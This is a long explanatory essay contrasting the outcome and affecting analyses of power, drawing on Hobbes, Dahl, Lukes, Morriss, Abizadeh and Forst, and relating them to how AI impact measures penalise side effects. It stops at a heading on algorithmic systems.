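# Effecting outcomes or affecting people: two analyses of power, and which one AI impact measures use

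## Two answers to the question of what power is

In social and political philosophy, power is something that people and groups, such as judges, parliaments and mobs, have and use. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Some hold that it is fundamentally the ability to bring about outcomes (the outcome analysis), and others that it is a matter of making a difference to other people (the affecting analysis). A version of this question has come up in artificial intelligence, where researchers have written formulas that penalise a system for changing too much around it. Every such formula needs some account of which changes count.

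The two analyses give different results for a castaway alone on an island. He has a knife, some timber and enough skill to build a shelter before the rains. He has power on the outcome analysis, because building the shelter is an outcome he can bring about, but none on the affecting analysis, however strong or clever he is, because there is nobody else on the island for him to affect.

### Hobbes and Dahl

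Both answers have long histories. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes them as the two great rival conceptions of power in modern social and political thought. One treats power as a relation between an agent and outcomes, and the other treats it as a relation between agents.

Accounts of the outcome analysis usually start with Thomas Hobbes. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a man's power as his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". The definition itself doesn't mention other people. The good is "apparent" because it need only seem good to the person pursuing it, so a castaway who builds a shelter that later collapses on him still had the power to build it. Hobbes divided these means into natural and instrumental powers. Natural powers are faculties of body and mind, such as strength,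 prudence and skill in the arts. Instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation, friends and good luck, are acquired through natural powers or by fortune, and people use them to acquire more. The castaway's craft is a natural power, and a knife salvaged from the wreck is presumably an instrumental one.

The standard modern formula for the affecting analysis comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that one person, A, has power over another, B, to the extent that A can get B to do what B "would not otherwise do". Dahl reached this formula through two cases. Suppose a man on a street corner commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do. Most people would think him mad if he insisted that he had power over them, since they were keeping right anyway. Now suppose a policeman stands at an intersection where most traffic goes straight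 ahead and orders it to turn, and it turns. The policeman does have power over the drivers. The drivers do as they are told in both cases, but only in the second would most of them have done something else without the command. Dahl went on to express this as a difference between two probabilities.

Dahl was less strict about the castaway than his formula suggests. He granted that in ordinary speech people also have power over animals and objects. He left those relations out because human beings alone would give a theorist enough to study, and because he thought social theory was interesting only when it dealt with human beings. Someone who accepts that choice of what to study could still agree that the castaway has another sort of power. The French philosopher Michel Foucault went further. As Abizadeh reports, Foucault distinguished power from mere capacity and said that power brings into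 play relations between individuals or groups. On that view, the castaway has a capacity to build, and it is a mistake to call that capacity power.

Hobbes himself is not wholly on one side. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), eleven years before *Leviathan*, he wrote that power simply is "the excess" of one man's power above another's, because equal powers, when opposed, destroy one another. If two equally strong people push on opposite sides of a door, the door stays where it is, and in practice neither has any power over its position. One of them would need a surplus of strength to move it. Taken strictly, this definition gives the castaway no power, because there is no one else's power to exceed. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* therefore treats the view in the early writings as a separate one, which a reader has to establish without relying on the later books. Some of the comparison may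 survive in *Leviathan*, since Hobbes there calls natural power the "eminence" of a person's faculties and gives extraordinary strength as an example, and a person is eminent or extraordinary only in comparison with other people.

### Power-to and power-over

Two terms recur in this literature. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, such as building a shelter or repealing a law. Power-over is an agent's ability to get another agent to do or undergo something. Dahl's formula mentions only what B does, and Gilabert explains in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* why the definition should include "or undergo". When a dictator's guards throw a dissident into a cell, the dictator has not persuaded or frightened the dissident into doing anything, but it would be odd to deny that he has power over the prisoner. Gilabert adds that the threat of prison frightens other people only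 because they believe the dictator has the power to carry it out.

The labels name abilities that nearly everyone admits exist. The outcome analysis and the affecting analysis differ over which of these abilities is fundamental, so each can account for most of the other's examples. Defenders of the outcome analysis can agree that the policeman has power over drivers. On their account, he can bring about the outcome that the traffic turns right, and this outcome happens to consist in what other people do. Gilabert defines power along these lines. An agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, and the agent may produce it through another person, a physical object or the agent's own self. Hobbes, too, counted having servants and friends as power, because he saw them as "strengths united".

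Apparent cases of power-to can also be redescribed as power over people. A minister repeals a law by getting legislators to vote, officials to draft and citizens to comply, so a defender of the affecting analysis will locate the minister's power in those relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists Amy Allen and the later work of Steven Lukes among those who treat power-over as a derivative form of power-to, and Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg among those who think the two phrases refer to fundamentally different concepts that no single account should combine.

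Not everyone who defines power as an ability would say that a castaway has it. The same encyclopedia entry places Hannah Arendt with the theorists of power-to, because she defined power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". But she also distinguished power sharply from strength, and wrote that power "springs up between men when they act together" and vanishes when they disperse, so on her account a castaway would have strength but no power.

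The castaway is a hard case because there is no second person to bring into the redescription. Once somebody else lands, even his power to build depends partly on the newcomer not stopping him. One way to reconcile the two analyses is to reserve the affecting analysis for *social* power and grant the castaway the more general power of an agent. *Partners and Patients* (Kolodny 2023) makes this distinction. It defines someone's social power over a kind of outcome as the capacity to effect it with the assistance of some people, "thereby affecting" others, whom Kolodny calls patients. The castaway has neither helpers nor patients. Kolodny is criticizing Abizadeh's definition of social power as the capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Abizadeh allows either group to be empty, and Kolodny objects that all power of agents then turns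 out to be social. The objection may be slightly hasty, since Abizadeh also ties social power to a social setting, which the island lacks. Even if Kolodny's distinction holds, it leaves open whether social power is a special case of the castaway's ability or something different in kind.

Kolodny's definition uses two similar-sounding verbs with different meanings. To effect something is to bring it about, and what a person effects is a state of affairs, such as that the shelter stands or that the law is gone. To affect something is to alter or impinge on what already exists, such as a person, in any way at all. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, emphasizes a similar contrast, and uses "effect" only where the agent accomplishes a preference, an intention or a plan. If an aspiring leader orders her would-be subjects to march and they loudly refuse, she has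 affected them, since they would not otherwise have shouted, but she has effected nothing that she wanted. For Abizadeh this is a failure of power. Dahl's formula, read literally, fits the refusal about as well as it fits obedience, because shouting is also something the crowd would not otherwise have done. The would-be leader therefore has power if power is affecting people, but not if it is effecting outcomes, which is the reverse of the castaway's case.

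### Having a power, using it and doing harm with it

An agent can have a power without exercising it. A castaway who spends the afternoon asleep on the beach still has the power to build a shelter. Lukes made the general point when he called power "a potentiality, not an actuality", one that its holder may never realise. This is also true of power-over. Abizadeh gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian marriage law gave him over his wife. Even if Mill refused ever to use that power, he still had it, because the law would have let him get his way against her if he had wanted to. He could not rid himself of it without a reform of the law.

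The distinction between having power and exercising it is separate from the distinction between the two analyses, although writers sometimes run them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the power-over tradition as defining power by its actual exercise. That fits Lukes's early formula, on which one person exercises power over another by affecting the other in a way contrary to the other's interests. It fits Dahl and the sociologist Max Weber less well, because their definitions are about abilities. Dahl wrote of what A *can* get B to do, and Weber wrote of the probability that someone will be in a position to carry out his own will despite resistance. Both definitions would cover Mill.

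Lukes's early formula also makes harm part of the definition of power-over, which most writers do not. A lifeguard who can get swimmers to turn back from a current has power over them, and they are better off for it. Abizadeh notes that power-over may be welcome or beneficial to the people under it. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* likewise reserves the words "domination" and "oppression" for power-over that unjustly harms those who lack it. Critics have often read more menace into Dahl's definition than it contains. According to *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015), the definition implies nothing about what B prefers, requires no compulsion and does not make one person's gain another's loss. *The four dimensions of power* (2020) observes that the sinister sense of "power" comes from everyday speech. Aristotle's classification of governments helps correct this habit. He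 paired each good form of rule with a corrupt one, monarchy with tyranny and aristocracy with oligarchy, so the same amount of power over the same subjects could belong to a good government or a corrupt one. Power-to is no safer than power-over, because an ability to bring about outcomes includes the ability to bring about terrible ones.

### What a penalty on impact has to count

Designers of AI systems run into these distinctions when they try to stop a system from changing things nobody asked it to change. A small example introduces the vocabulary. A robot has to clear boxes off the floor of a storeroom, and a door leads to a second room.

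A *state* describes everything relevant at one moment, such as where the boxes and the robot are, whether the door can open, and who is in the back room. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as lifting a box. It leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens, and it is higher when more of the floor is clear. The robot, or the training process that shapes it, looks for the course of action that collects the most reward over time. The robot's *attainable value*, also known as attainable utility, is the total reward it could expect to collect from its present state onward if it acted as well as it could. Attainable value depends on the goal as well as the state. A robot standing among the boxes with a full battery may be well placed to clear the floor but badly placed to fetch something from the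 back room.

If the robot clears the floor by stacking every box against the door, it still earns full reward. The blocked door is a *side effect*, a change that is not part of the task and does not affect the reward. Designers could add a term to the reward for doors, but they would then need one for windows, wiring and everything else the robot might disturb, and they would be sure to forget something. They use an *impact measure* to try to avoid making this list. It is a formula that scores how much an action changes things in general. The designers multiply the score by a weight they choose and subtract the result from the reward. This gives the robot an incentive to clear the floor in a way that changes less of everything else.

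A change is a difference from some other situation, called the *baseline*. One candidate is the state before the robot started, but that would penalize the robot for a cup of coffee that somebody else spilled while it was working. Another is the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing. The coffee gets spilled in that state too, so the robot receives no penalty for it. Dahl's "otherwise" also refers to a baseline, in this case for people's behaviour. The man on the street corner has no power over the drivers because they behave just as they would if he were silent.

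A baseline fixes what the designers compare a result with, and they must still decide which quantity to compare. They might count outcomes, in which case the robot pays for every box that ends up somewhere new, whether or not anyone minds. They might count abilities, and compare what the robot could go on to achieve after stacking the boxes with what it could have achieved if it had stood still. Such a formula scores powers that the robot has, including ones that it will never exercise. Or they might count effects on people, which requires the formula to contain some representation of a person and of what that person can do or would want. (An "agent" in this technical literature is any system that chooses actions. Abizadeh and Gilabert reserve the kind of power they study for agents with intentions, so whether a robot can have power in their sense is a further matter.)

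A single action can change some of these quantities much more than others. Suppose a robot in a storeroom stacks boxes against the door to a back room while somebody is inside. A count of outcomes is high because many boxes have moved, but it would be just as high if the robot had stacked them harmlessly along the opposite wall. If the robot can remove the whole stack in half a minute, its own abilities have hardly changed. The person in the back room cannot move the boxes and has lost the only way out.

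## Power as the ability to effect outcomes

The political theorist Peter Morriss described a case much like the blocked storeroom. If Abel cannot get out of a locked room, Morriss wrote, it won't matter to him whether somebody locked him in on purpose or by mistake, or the wind blew the door shut. In all three cases, he lacks the power to leave. Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, second edition 2002) is the main defence of the outcome analysis. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of reading notes that quotes the book at length, calls his view a minority one. But Steven Lukes, whose early work Morriss attacked, has praised the book as the most acute and systematic analysis of the concept.

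### Two verbs

Morriss's argument begins with the difference between the verbs "affect" and "effect", which take different objects. Someone can affect a person but not effect one, and can effect a state of affairs that does not yet exist but not affect it. For example, a campaigner who gets a town to build a bridge has effected a state of affairs in which the river has a bridge over it. She probably also affected people, such as the ferryman, but she could not have affected the bridge before it was built, because there was nothing to alter.

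Lukes wrote in 1974 that the notion behind all talk of power is that A in some way affects B. Morriss replied that this describes influence. A teacher whose pupils pick up her accent has influenced them even if she never noticed, and such influence need not accomplish anything. He held that power is concerned with effecting outcomes. To defend that claim, he had to show that people can affect others without exercising power and can have power without affecting anyone.

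### Affecting people without exercising power

Suppose a man takes out a well-filled wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief who sees the wallet robs him. The thief would not have robbed him if he had kept the wallet in his pocket. Read literally, Dahl's formula absurdly implies that the victim exercised power over the thief, because he got the thief to do something the thief would not otherwise have done.

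According to Fair Start Movement, Morriss took the wallet case from an earlier writer and added two others. In one, a driver overturns his car and leaves the insurance company with the bill. In the other, a financier's bankruptcy ruins thousands of his investors.

The affecting analysis comes in more than one version, and these cases don't count equally against all of them. Lukes wrote that people affect one another all the time, and that the concept of power picks out only the ways that are significant. His early test of significance was whether A affects B contrary to B's interests. The almsgiver does not harm the thief's interests, so Lukes could set the wallet case aside. He would have more trouble with the financier, who damages the interests of thousands of people just as he loses most of his own power.

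The aspiring leader whose subjects loudly refuse to march is a better case against Dahl than the almsgiver. Abizadeh credits it to the political theorist Terence Ball. A defender of Dahl might dismiss the almsgiver because he was not trying to do anything to the thief. But the leader is trying to make her subjects act, and they do act because of her. To exclude her, the defender has to add that they must do what she wanted, which makes accomplishment part of the definition.

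### Having power without affecting anything

The castaway in the previous section can bring about outcomes without affecting other people. Morriss made the stronger claim that someone can have the power to effect an outcome without being able to affect anything at all. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a person owns a machine that makes rain fall within six hours of pressing a button. On some clear mornings, it is going to rain later anyway. Does the owner have the power to make rain on those days, or only on days that would otherwise stay dry?

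Morriss thought the answer depends on why someone would ask. A gardener who wants her plants watered doesn't care whether the water comes from the machine or the weather. She cares about being able to *ensure* rain, and the machine lets her do that every day, even when it would rain anyway. This is more contentious than the castaway's power to build a shelter, since many people would say that the weather causes the rain on a wet day. A theorist can accept the outcome analysis for the castaway but still disagree with Morriss about the machine.

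### Where the word comes from

Hanna Pitkin had argued for a similar view in 1972, based on the word's origin. "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Pitkin took this to suggest that power is whatever makes somebody able to do something, their "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *On the Concept of Power* (2015), Parietti names her as the forerunner of Morriss's argument and suggests that English speakers may overlook the link between power and ability because their noun "power" looks nothing like their verb "can".

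The origin of a word is weak evidence about what it means now. "Nice", for example, comes from a Latin word for ignorant but no longer means that. Parietti also supplies some evidence against his own suggestion. He finds confusion about power even more common in French and Italian, where the noun and the verb still match. Pitkin didn't think the root settled everything either. She went on to treat power-to and power-over as different concepts, which is not what Morriss wanted from the argument.

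Morriss also appealed to current usage, observing that people speak far more often of someone's power *to* do something than of power *over* someone, as when they contrast a British prime minister's power to dissolve Parliament with an American president's lack of it. This is better evidence than etymology, but it shows only which phrase is more common, and the rarer one could still describe what students of politics most need to understand.

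### What people need the concept for

Another of Morriss's arguments depends less on language. He held that people need a concept of power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes, and that defining power as an ability to effect outcomes serves each purpose better than defining it as a relation between people.

The practical purpose is to find out what people can do, because we either want their help or fear what they might do. Brian Barry, another political theorist, remarked that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. If it wants a contract signed, it gains nothing by bribing an official who can upset everyone in the ministry but can't get the contract signed.

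The moral purpose is to decide whom to hold responsible. A nurse accused of letting a patient die can clear herself by showing that nothing she could have done would have saved him. If she could have saved him and chose not to, she can be blamed for the omission. Both judgements depend on whether she was able to bring about a particular outcome.

The evaluative purpose is to judge a society by how far it enables its citizens to get what they need or want, and how far it puts some of them under the power of others. Morriss accepted that the idea of power-over is useful for judging the second, but he treated it as one kind of power-to. He argued that people object to subjection because of what it stops those subjected to it from doing.

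This last step is doubtful. Abel may not care who shut the door while he is looking for a way out, but most people would care afterwards. If the police hold a man for a week without charge, he has a grievance that a climber trapped for a week by a rockfall does not, though both have lost the same freedom of movement. Someone judging a society has good reason to count the first case separately.

In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue by Hayward and Lukes, Lukes calls Morriss's question excellent and accepts all three purposes, but he argues that each requires people to identify the agents who can affect others' interests. He adds a political purpose, using the example of the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and racially oppressed people in American cities. Some of the officials involved are corrupt, while others make routine decisions and may not see a problem. Citizens want to know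 who these officials are, both to blame them for the past and to get something different done in future.

Lukes's purposes are broader than Morriss's, but his housing example is consistent with the outcome analysis. He calls the officials powerful because they could make a difference to a fixable problem, which is an ability to bring about an outcome. By this time Lukes had accepted that power-to is the more general notion, though he had earlier objected that it obscures conflict. Morriss answered that objection by saying, as Fair Start Movement quotes him, that anyone interested in conflict can study people's power "to kick others around" or to win.

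### Ability and ableness

If power is an ability, a theory of power has to explain what it takes to be able to do something. Morriss distinguished *ability*, which is what a person could do under suitable conditions, from what he called *ableness*, which is what a person can do in their actual conditions. In his example, poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since chewing it takes no special skill, but they lack the ableness because they can't afford any.

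Ability and ableness are both dispositional: they concern what would happen in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Such claims always assume some conditions. Dowding (2008) points out in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that people judge how fragile ordinary objects are at the temperatures at which they handle them, whereas a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. A description of someone's ability assumes favourable conditions, such as a plate of caviar on the table, while a description of their ableness takes conditions as they are, including prices and wages.

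The difference between ability and ableness matters when people compete. A hundred musicians can all have the ability to conduct the same orchestra on the same evening, but only one of them can have the podium. Ableness also doesn't add up in a simple way. A buyer with enough money for one car may be able to buy any car on the forecourt, but that doesn't mean she can buy them all.

For most of the purposes Morriss listed, ableness seems the more useful idea. The ability to eat caviar is of no use to someone who can't afford it, and a critic of her society will want to know what she can do with the money she has. Dowding applies the distinction to the economist Amartya Sen's "capabilities", which are the things a person is really in a position to do or be. He argues that capabilities reduce to individual power, and that measuring them properly requires Morriss's distinction.

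Barry agreed that ableness was important but denied that it was power, because he thought power needs some resistance to overcome. Morriss found this odd, because a ruler nobody dares oppose would then have no power and would gain it only when a rebellion began. Barry himself had accepted that a person's ableness grows as other people's resistance shrinks.

Voting is a harder test. Suppose two members of a three-person committee have voted on opposite sides. The third is *pivotal*, because her vote decides whether the motion passes. She has one vote like everyone else, so the rules give her no special ability, but it seems natural to say that she is able to decide the matter today. That was roughly Barry's view. In *Ableness and ability*, Dowding (1990) argued that the pivotal voter has neither ability nor ableness, and that Morriss's distinction fails as a point of logic in this case. He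 still thought that a similar distinction, drawn on normative grounds, was important for understanding power and liberty. In his 2008 article, however, he calls Morriss's own distinction important.

### Accomplishing something one favours

The wallet case exposes a gap in the distinction between affecting and effecting. Morriss explained effecting as bringing something about or accomplishing it, but these are not quite the same. In one ordinary sense the almsgiver helped to bring the robbery about, since his display of the wallet was among its causes, but he did not accomplish it. The verdict that he exercised no power therefore depends on the narrower meaning, which a reader can't infer from the verb alone.

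Abizadeh reserves "effect" for accomplishing what an agent prefers, intends or plans, and uses "affect" for merely causing something. He says that he is stipulating these meanings, and he defends them by their fit with clear cases of power. In his view, an agent's power is at its core a capacity to obtain what the agent might want, an idea close to Hobbes's "apparent good".

He then sets three tests for whether someone has exercised power in bringing about an outcome:

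- The *welcome test* is whether the agent favoured the outcome. When the question is whether someone has a power that they may never use, the test becomes hypothetical: if they were to favour the outcome, would it come about?
- The *intentional action test* is whether the outcome came about by way of something that the agent did intentionally.
- The *linkage test* is whether the agent's favouring the outcome helps to explain the intention with which they acted.

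(Abizadeh also recognises a passive kind of power, which has to meet only the welcome test.)

The almsgiver fails the welcome test because he did not want anyone to rob him. In Abizadeh's variation, the man with the wallet is an undercover police officer trying to catch a known mugger, and he does exercise power when the mugger takes the bait. The officer can display the wallet as the almsgiver did, and the thief can behave the same way in both cases, so the difference is what the man with the wallet wants. The aspiring leader also fails the test, because she did not want her subjects to refuse.

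The linkage test excludes good luck. Suppose a man who hates his neighbour's tree knocks it down by accident while parking his van. He parked intentionally and is delighted with the result, but his dislike of the tree had nothing to do with how he parked. He therefore caused the tree to fall without exercising power to effect that outcome.

Abizadeh's most detailed example is a movie mogul who uses his control over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. The women come to fear him, and a culture of deference to his artistic judgement develops on set. After years of apparent impunity, he goes to prison. He intended the rapes, so they pass all three tests. He caused his own imprisonment, but he did not effect it, because he neither intended nor favoured it.

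The culture of deference is the hardest of these outcomes to classify, because the mogul never set out to create it. But he did favour it, and his intentional actions produced it. Abizadeh links his liking for deference to those actions through a more general preference for subordinating women. This preference helps to explain why the mogul coerced the actresses, and his liking for deference on set is another instance of it. Abizadeh concludes that the mogul exercised power in effecting the culture as well as the rapes, whereas a definition limited to intended results would have left the culture out.

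An agent can also pass the linkage test without favouring any particular result. Abizadeh describes a devout tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives and is indifferent to what happens to his subjects, although their well-being depends entirely on him. The tyrant does favour acting as he does and having his actions take effect, and for Abizadeh this is enough to link him to the whole set of consequences. The same reasoning covers consequences that an agent regrets but accepts as part of that set.

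It is hard to deny that the tyrant has and uses great power, so the account has to accommodate him. But doing so makes the welcome test much easier to pass. A mogul who fully expected his actions to land him in prison, and thought them worth it anyway, would, it seems, have exercised power in effecting his own imprisonment. This is awkward for an account that starts from the claim that the almsgiver did not exercise power in getting himself robbed.

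### What a definition leaves out

Parietti agrees with Morriss that power-to comes first, though he thinks Morriss retreated slightly from that claim in 2002. He argues, however, that Morriss has not defined power, because saying that people have power if they *can* do something only means that they have power if they have the power to do it. In his view, replacing "can" with "ability" or "ableness" just adds a step to the circular definition. He proposes that the concept of power belongs with possibility, as opposed to necessity, and that power is not a thing or property an observer could detect.

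The charge of circularity is fair if the aim is to explain power to someone who doesn't know what it is to be able to do something. But it doesn't favor the affecting analysis, since Dahl's formula also depends on what A "can" get B to do. Parietti uses that word to argue that power-over depends on power-to. A circular definition can also be informative about cases. For example, Morriss's account implies that the castaway has power and that the almsgiver exercised none, and people who share an idea of "can" might still disagree about both.

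In his 2008 article, Dowding takes issue with what Morriss had called the *vehicle fallacy*, the mistake of identifying a power with whatever it rests on. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is only the vehicle of that power. Morriss argued that a person's power is likewise not the same as her money or other resources, which conflicts with Hobbes's definition of power as "present means".

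Dowding replied that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relative to what other people have. The power of money depends on its distribution. If every bidder at an auction has twice as much to spend, nobody is better placed to win. Dowding concluded that the concept of power itself must include strategic considerations, such as how other people will respond to what an agent does.

He also cites studies of US state supreme courts. Where judges voted in order of seniority, decisions agreed with the first voters more often than where judges voted in reverse or random order, presumably because later voters respond to earlier ones. Each judge had one vote under every arrangement, so a list of individual resources would not show the difference.

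Morriss can say that all of this belongs to ableness, since other people's likely responses are among the existing conditions. But those conditions change when somebody acts on them. A union may be able to win a pay rise if the employer keeps behaving as it does now, but not if the employer reacts to a strike by closing the plant. Saying what the union is able to do requires deciding whether to hold the employer's present behaviour fixed or allow for its reaction, and the definition of ableness doesn't specify which.

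## Power as making a difference to other people

Suppose John Stuart Mill never used his legal power over his wife and refused her nothing. She could then travel, publish and spend money as she liked. In her actual conditions, she could do as much as a woman who needed nobody's permission, but those conditions included a husband who could have said no. Defenders of the affecting analysis think a theory of power should distinguish these two women at the outset, because only one of them is subject to somebody else.

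A defender of the outcome analysis can find the difference in Mill's abilities instead of his wife's, since he was able to bring it about that she stayed at home. But he was also able to bring it about that the garden had a new fence, and the general idea of an ability doesn't distinguish the two. People who study politics care far more about the first kind of ability and want a concept that picks it out.

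In the 1974 essay that opens *Power* (2005), Lukes made a similar complaint about the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons had defined power as a capacity to get people to perform obligations that serve collective goals, and he refused to call a bare threat a use of power. On that definition, a government that taxes people to build a dam exercises power, but a gang that takes the same money at gunpoint does not. Lukes objected that definitions of this kind cover only power-to, so that the conflict between the powerful and the people under them "disappears altogether from view". The objection is weaker against Morriss, whose definition covers any ability, including the gang's. Against him, it amounts to a complaint that his definition gives the most important cases no special place.

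In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a moral reason for analysing power over people separately from power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes. He thinks that power-to mostly raises questions about whether a society distributes abilities fairly, which theories of justice already address. Being under someone's power raises a further objection, because it makes two people unequal even if the stronger one behaves well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps would work on nearly all smartphones. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed information to human contact tracers. Someone could think the companies struck the right balance and still object that public health authorities should have made the decision, an objection that an assessment of the outcome alone would miss.

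### Dahl's subtraction

The words "to the extent" in Dahl's formula allow for more and less power. Dahl measured the amount by subtracting one probability from another:

M = (probability that B does X if A acts) − (probability that B does X if A does not act)

The M comes from *Macht*, the German word for power. Suppose a manager wants an employee to stay late. If she asks him, the probability that he stays is 0.8. If she says nothing, it is 0.3. Her power over him in this respect is M = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If he were equally likely to stay whether or not she asked, M would be zero, however often he stayed.

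In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl would leave that chance unchanged, so M, the change in probability, is zero. A threat to fail Jones in the course would raise the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. Because M depends on the means used, even between the same two people, it measures what one person can get another to do by a particular means and is a poor guide to how powerful anyone is in general.

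M can also be negative. Dahl imagined asking his son to stay at home on Saturday and mow the lawn, which inevitably led the boy to go swimming instead. If the boy would stay at home with probability 0.6 without the request and 0.1 with it, M is −0.5. Dahl was willing to call this negative power, though he admitted that people don't ordinarily think of it as power.

The subtraction leaves out what A wants. A father who hopes for a mown lawn and a father who secretly wants his son to get some exercise would both score −0.5, although only the second got what he wanted. Dahl acknowledged that someone has to decide which response counts as positive, and that A's intention is only one possible basis for that decision. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that the verbal formula takes more account of what A wants than the arithmetic does, because to "get" someone to do something normally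 implies a purpose. He also points out that Dahl added A's preferences to the definition in 1976. That revision brings Dahl closer to the outcome analysis, since A now has to obtain something that A prefers.

M also doesn't show whether A caused the change. Dahl wanted to avoid philosophical disputes about causation, so he required only that A act before B responds and that there be some connection between them. When he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, they had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote itself as evidence. Dahl called the resulting difficulty "the problem of the chameleon". A senator who always guessed which side would win and joined it would appear to have great influence, since every bill he supported would pass and every bill he opposed would fail, even though the Senate was actually influencing him.

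Finally, M does not reflect what B does or how many people do it. Dahl compared his ability to get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon with the ability of the New Haven police to stop half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought no single scale could validly combine the type of response, the number of people and the change in probability. A researcher had to decide which cases were comparable based on the purpose of the research.

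### Which effects are significant

Someone who shouts across the street will make almost any stranger turn round, so their M is close to 1. A moneylender who raises the chance that a desperate debtor will sell a kidney from 0 to 5% has an M of only 0.05. Hardly anyone would say the person shouting has more power, so a large change in the probability of someone's action is not necessarily an important one.

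Lukes took affecting people to be the core of all talk of power, but he required the effect to be significant. Otherwise, taking the last seat on a bus or coughing in a library would count as power. He cited White's *The Problem of Power* (1972) on this point.

White uses "affecting" in the widest possible sense, so he also has to address significance. In a footnote, he remarks that it hardly makes sense to ask whether a doodle could significantly affect a piece of paper, unless the paper is a will. The ink may be the same in both cases, but the doodle on the will matters because somebody may lose an inheritance. In this example, at least, the significance of a change depends on its consequences for someone, which a description of the physical change would not reveal. White also argues that no simple, complete definition of an exercise of power is possible.

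Lukes's early test for power was harm to B's interests, so his definition depends on what counts as an interest, and he described three views of that. A liberal takes people's interests to be the policy preferences they express through political participation. A reformist adds preferences that the political system keeps from being heard. A radical holds that the system may have shaped people's wants against their own interests, and asks what they would want if they could choose for themselves. Lukes took the radical view. He thought the supreme exercise of power might be to get people to want what you want them to want, because then they have no grievance and there is no conflict for a researcher to observe.

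This test excludes beneficial power, such as the lifeguard's power over swimmers. Lukes considered the case where A acts in B's real interests by overriding B's present preferences. He was inclined to say that A then has only "short-term power", which ends when B recognises those interests. That is hard to believe of seat belt laws, because a driver who comes to agree with the law will still get a fine for breaking it.

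Dahl thought the definition of power should not mention interests. According to Baldwin, he argued that if "power" and "interests" are defined separately, people can still say everything they wanted to say about the two. They can say that a minister has power over farmers and add that she uses it against their interests. Separate definitions work well for deciding whether A has any power over B, but less well for deciding who has more power. Lukes later compared a judge who can impose the death penalty with one who can choose among a wider range of lesser sentences. Most people would call the first judge more powerful, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning how much the defendant has at stake.

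A researcher seems to need a theory of interests to say how significant one person's effect on another is, but not to establish that the effect exists. The researcher could settle significance by convention, as Dahl did when he let the purpose of the research decide which cases were comparable, but that purpose usually relies on a judgement about interests. For example, political scientists count senators' votes and ignore their lunch orders because the votes matter more to the people who live under the laws.

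Such a theory also has to deal with conflicting interests. One of Lukes's examples was Gary, Indiana, where US Steel delayed action on air pollution without doing very much. Clean air was in the residents' interests, but many of them worked in steel. Baldwin complains that Lukes kept assuming, in parentheses, that cleaner air would not cause unemployment. If it would have, we can't say whether the company's influence went against the residents' interests without first deciding how much unemployment the cleaner air was worth.

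### Conduct, interests and reasons

Dahl measures power by changes in what people do, and Lukes's early work tests for it by damage to their interests. The German philosopher Rainer Forst defines it by changes in their reasons. As Gilabert quotes him, power is A's capacity "to motivate B to think or do something" that B would not otherwise have thought or done. Forst calls this "noumenal" power, after the Greek word for mind. A has to give B what B accepts as a good enough reason, and B has to respond as A intended, so a man whose full wallet tempts a thief does not count as having power over the thief.

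The reason need not be a good one. B might accept it after careful thought, out of fear or because of an ideological delusion. Forst says that pointing a gun at someone gives them a reason to act, so an armed robber exercises noumenal power when the victim hands over the money. Gilabert praises this neutrality because it lets people who disagree about whether power is good or bad discuss the same thing.

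Changes in conduct, interests and reasons can occur separately:

- A canteen swaps the positions of two equally good salads, and more diners take the one that is now nearer. Their conduct has changed, but they are no worse off and have not accepted any new reason.
- A company quietly cuts its contributions to a pension scheme. An employee who hasn't heard about it behaves and thinks exactly as before, but she will be poorer when she retires.
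- A speech convinces a voter that a tax is unjust, but she was going to vote against it anyway. Only her reasons have changed.

The affecting analysis is therefore a family of views, and its members can disagree about whether someone has exercised power at all.

Forst's version has the most trouble with physical force. If a ruler orders protesters to leave a square and they go, the order has worked through their reasons. If the police have to carry them away, Forst thinks that power has failed, because the ruler is treating the protesters as objects. Gilabert answers that one kind of power has failed and the ruler is using another. Suppose a dictator has one protester shot in order to frighten a second. The dictator changes the second protester's reasons but uses sheer physical power on the first. Dictators buy weapons to get rid of opponents as well as to frighten them. Gilabert concludes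 that noumenal power is a very important part of power, but only a part. He also complains that Forst never explains what a good definition should achieve, which makes the exclusion of force look like a stipulation.

Besch reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?* (2021). He argues that people can sometimes comply with power by failing to do something, without acting intentionally. For example, if a council that wants no objections publishes a planning notice where nobody will see it, the residents don't object, but they haven't accepted a reason to keep quiet. Forst could reply that the council has closed off their access to reasons, and he says elsewhere that power can "seal off" the space of reasons. But Besch thinks that if Forst stretches "noumenal" to cover every case, the claim becomes trivial, since even a rock face can give a climber a reason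 to turn back.

### The power of algorithmic systems

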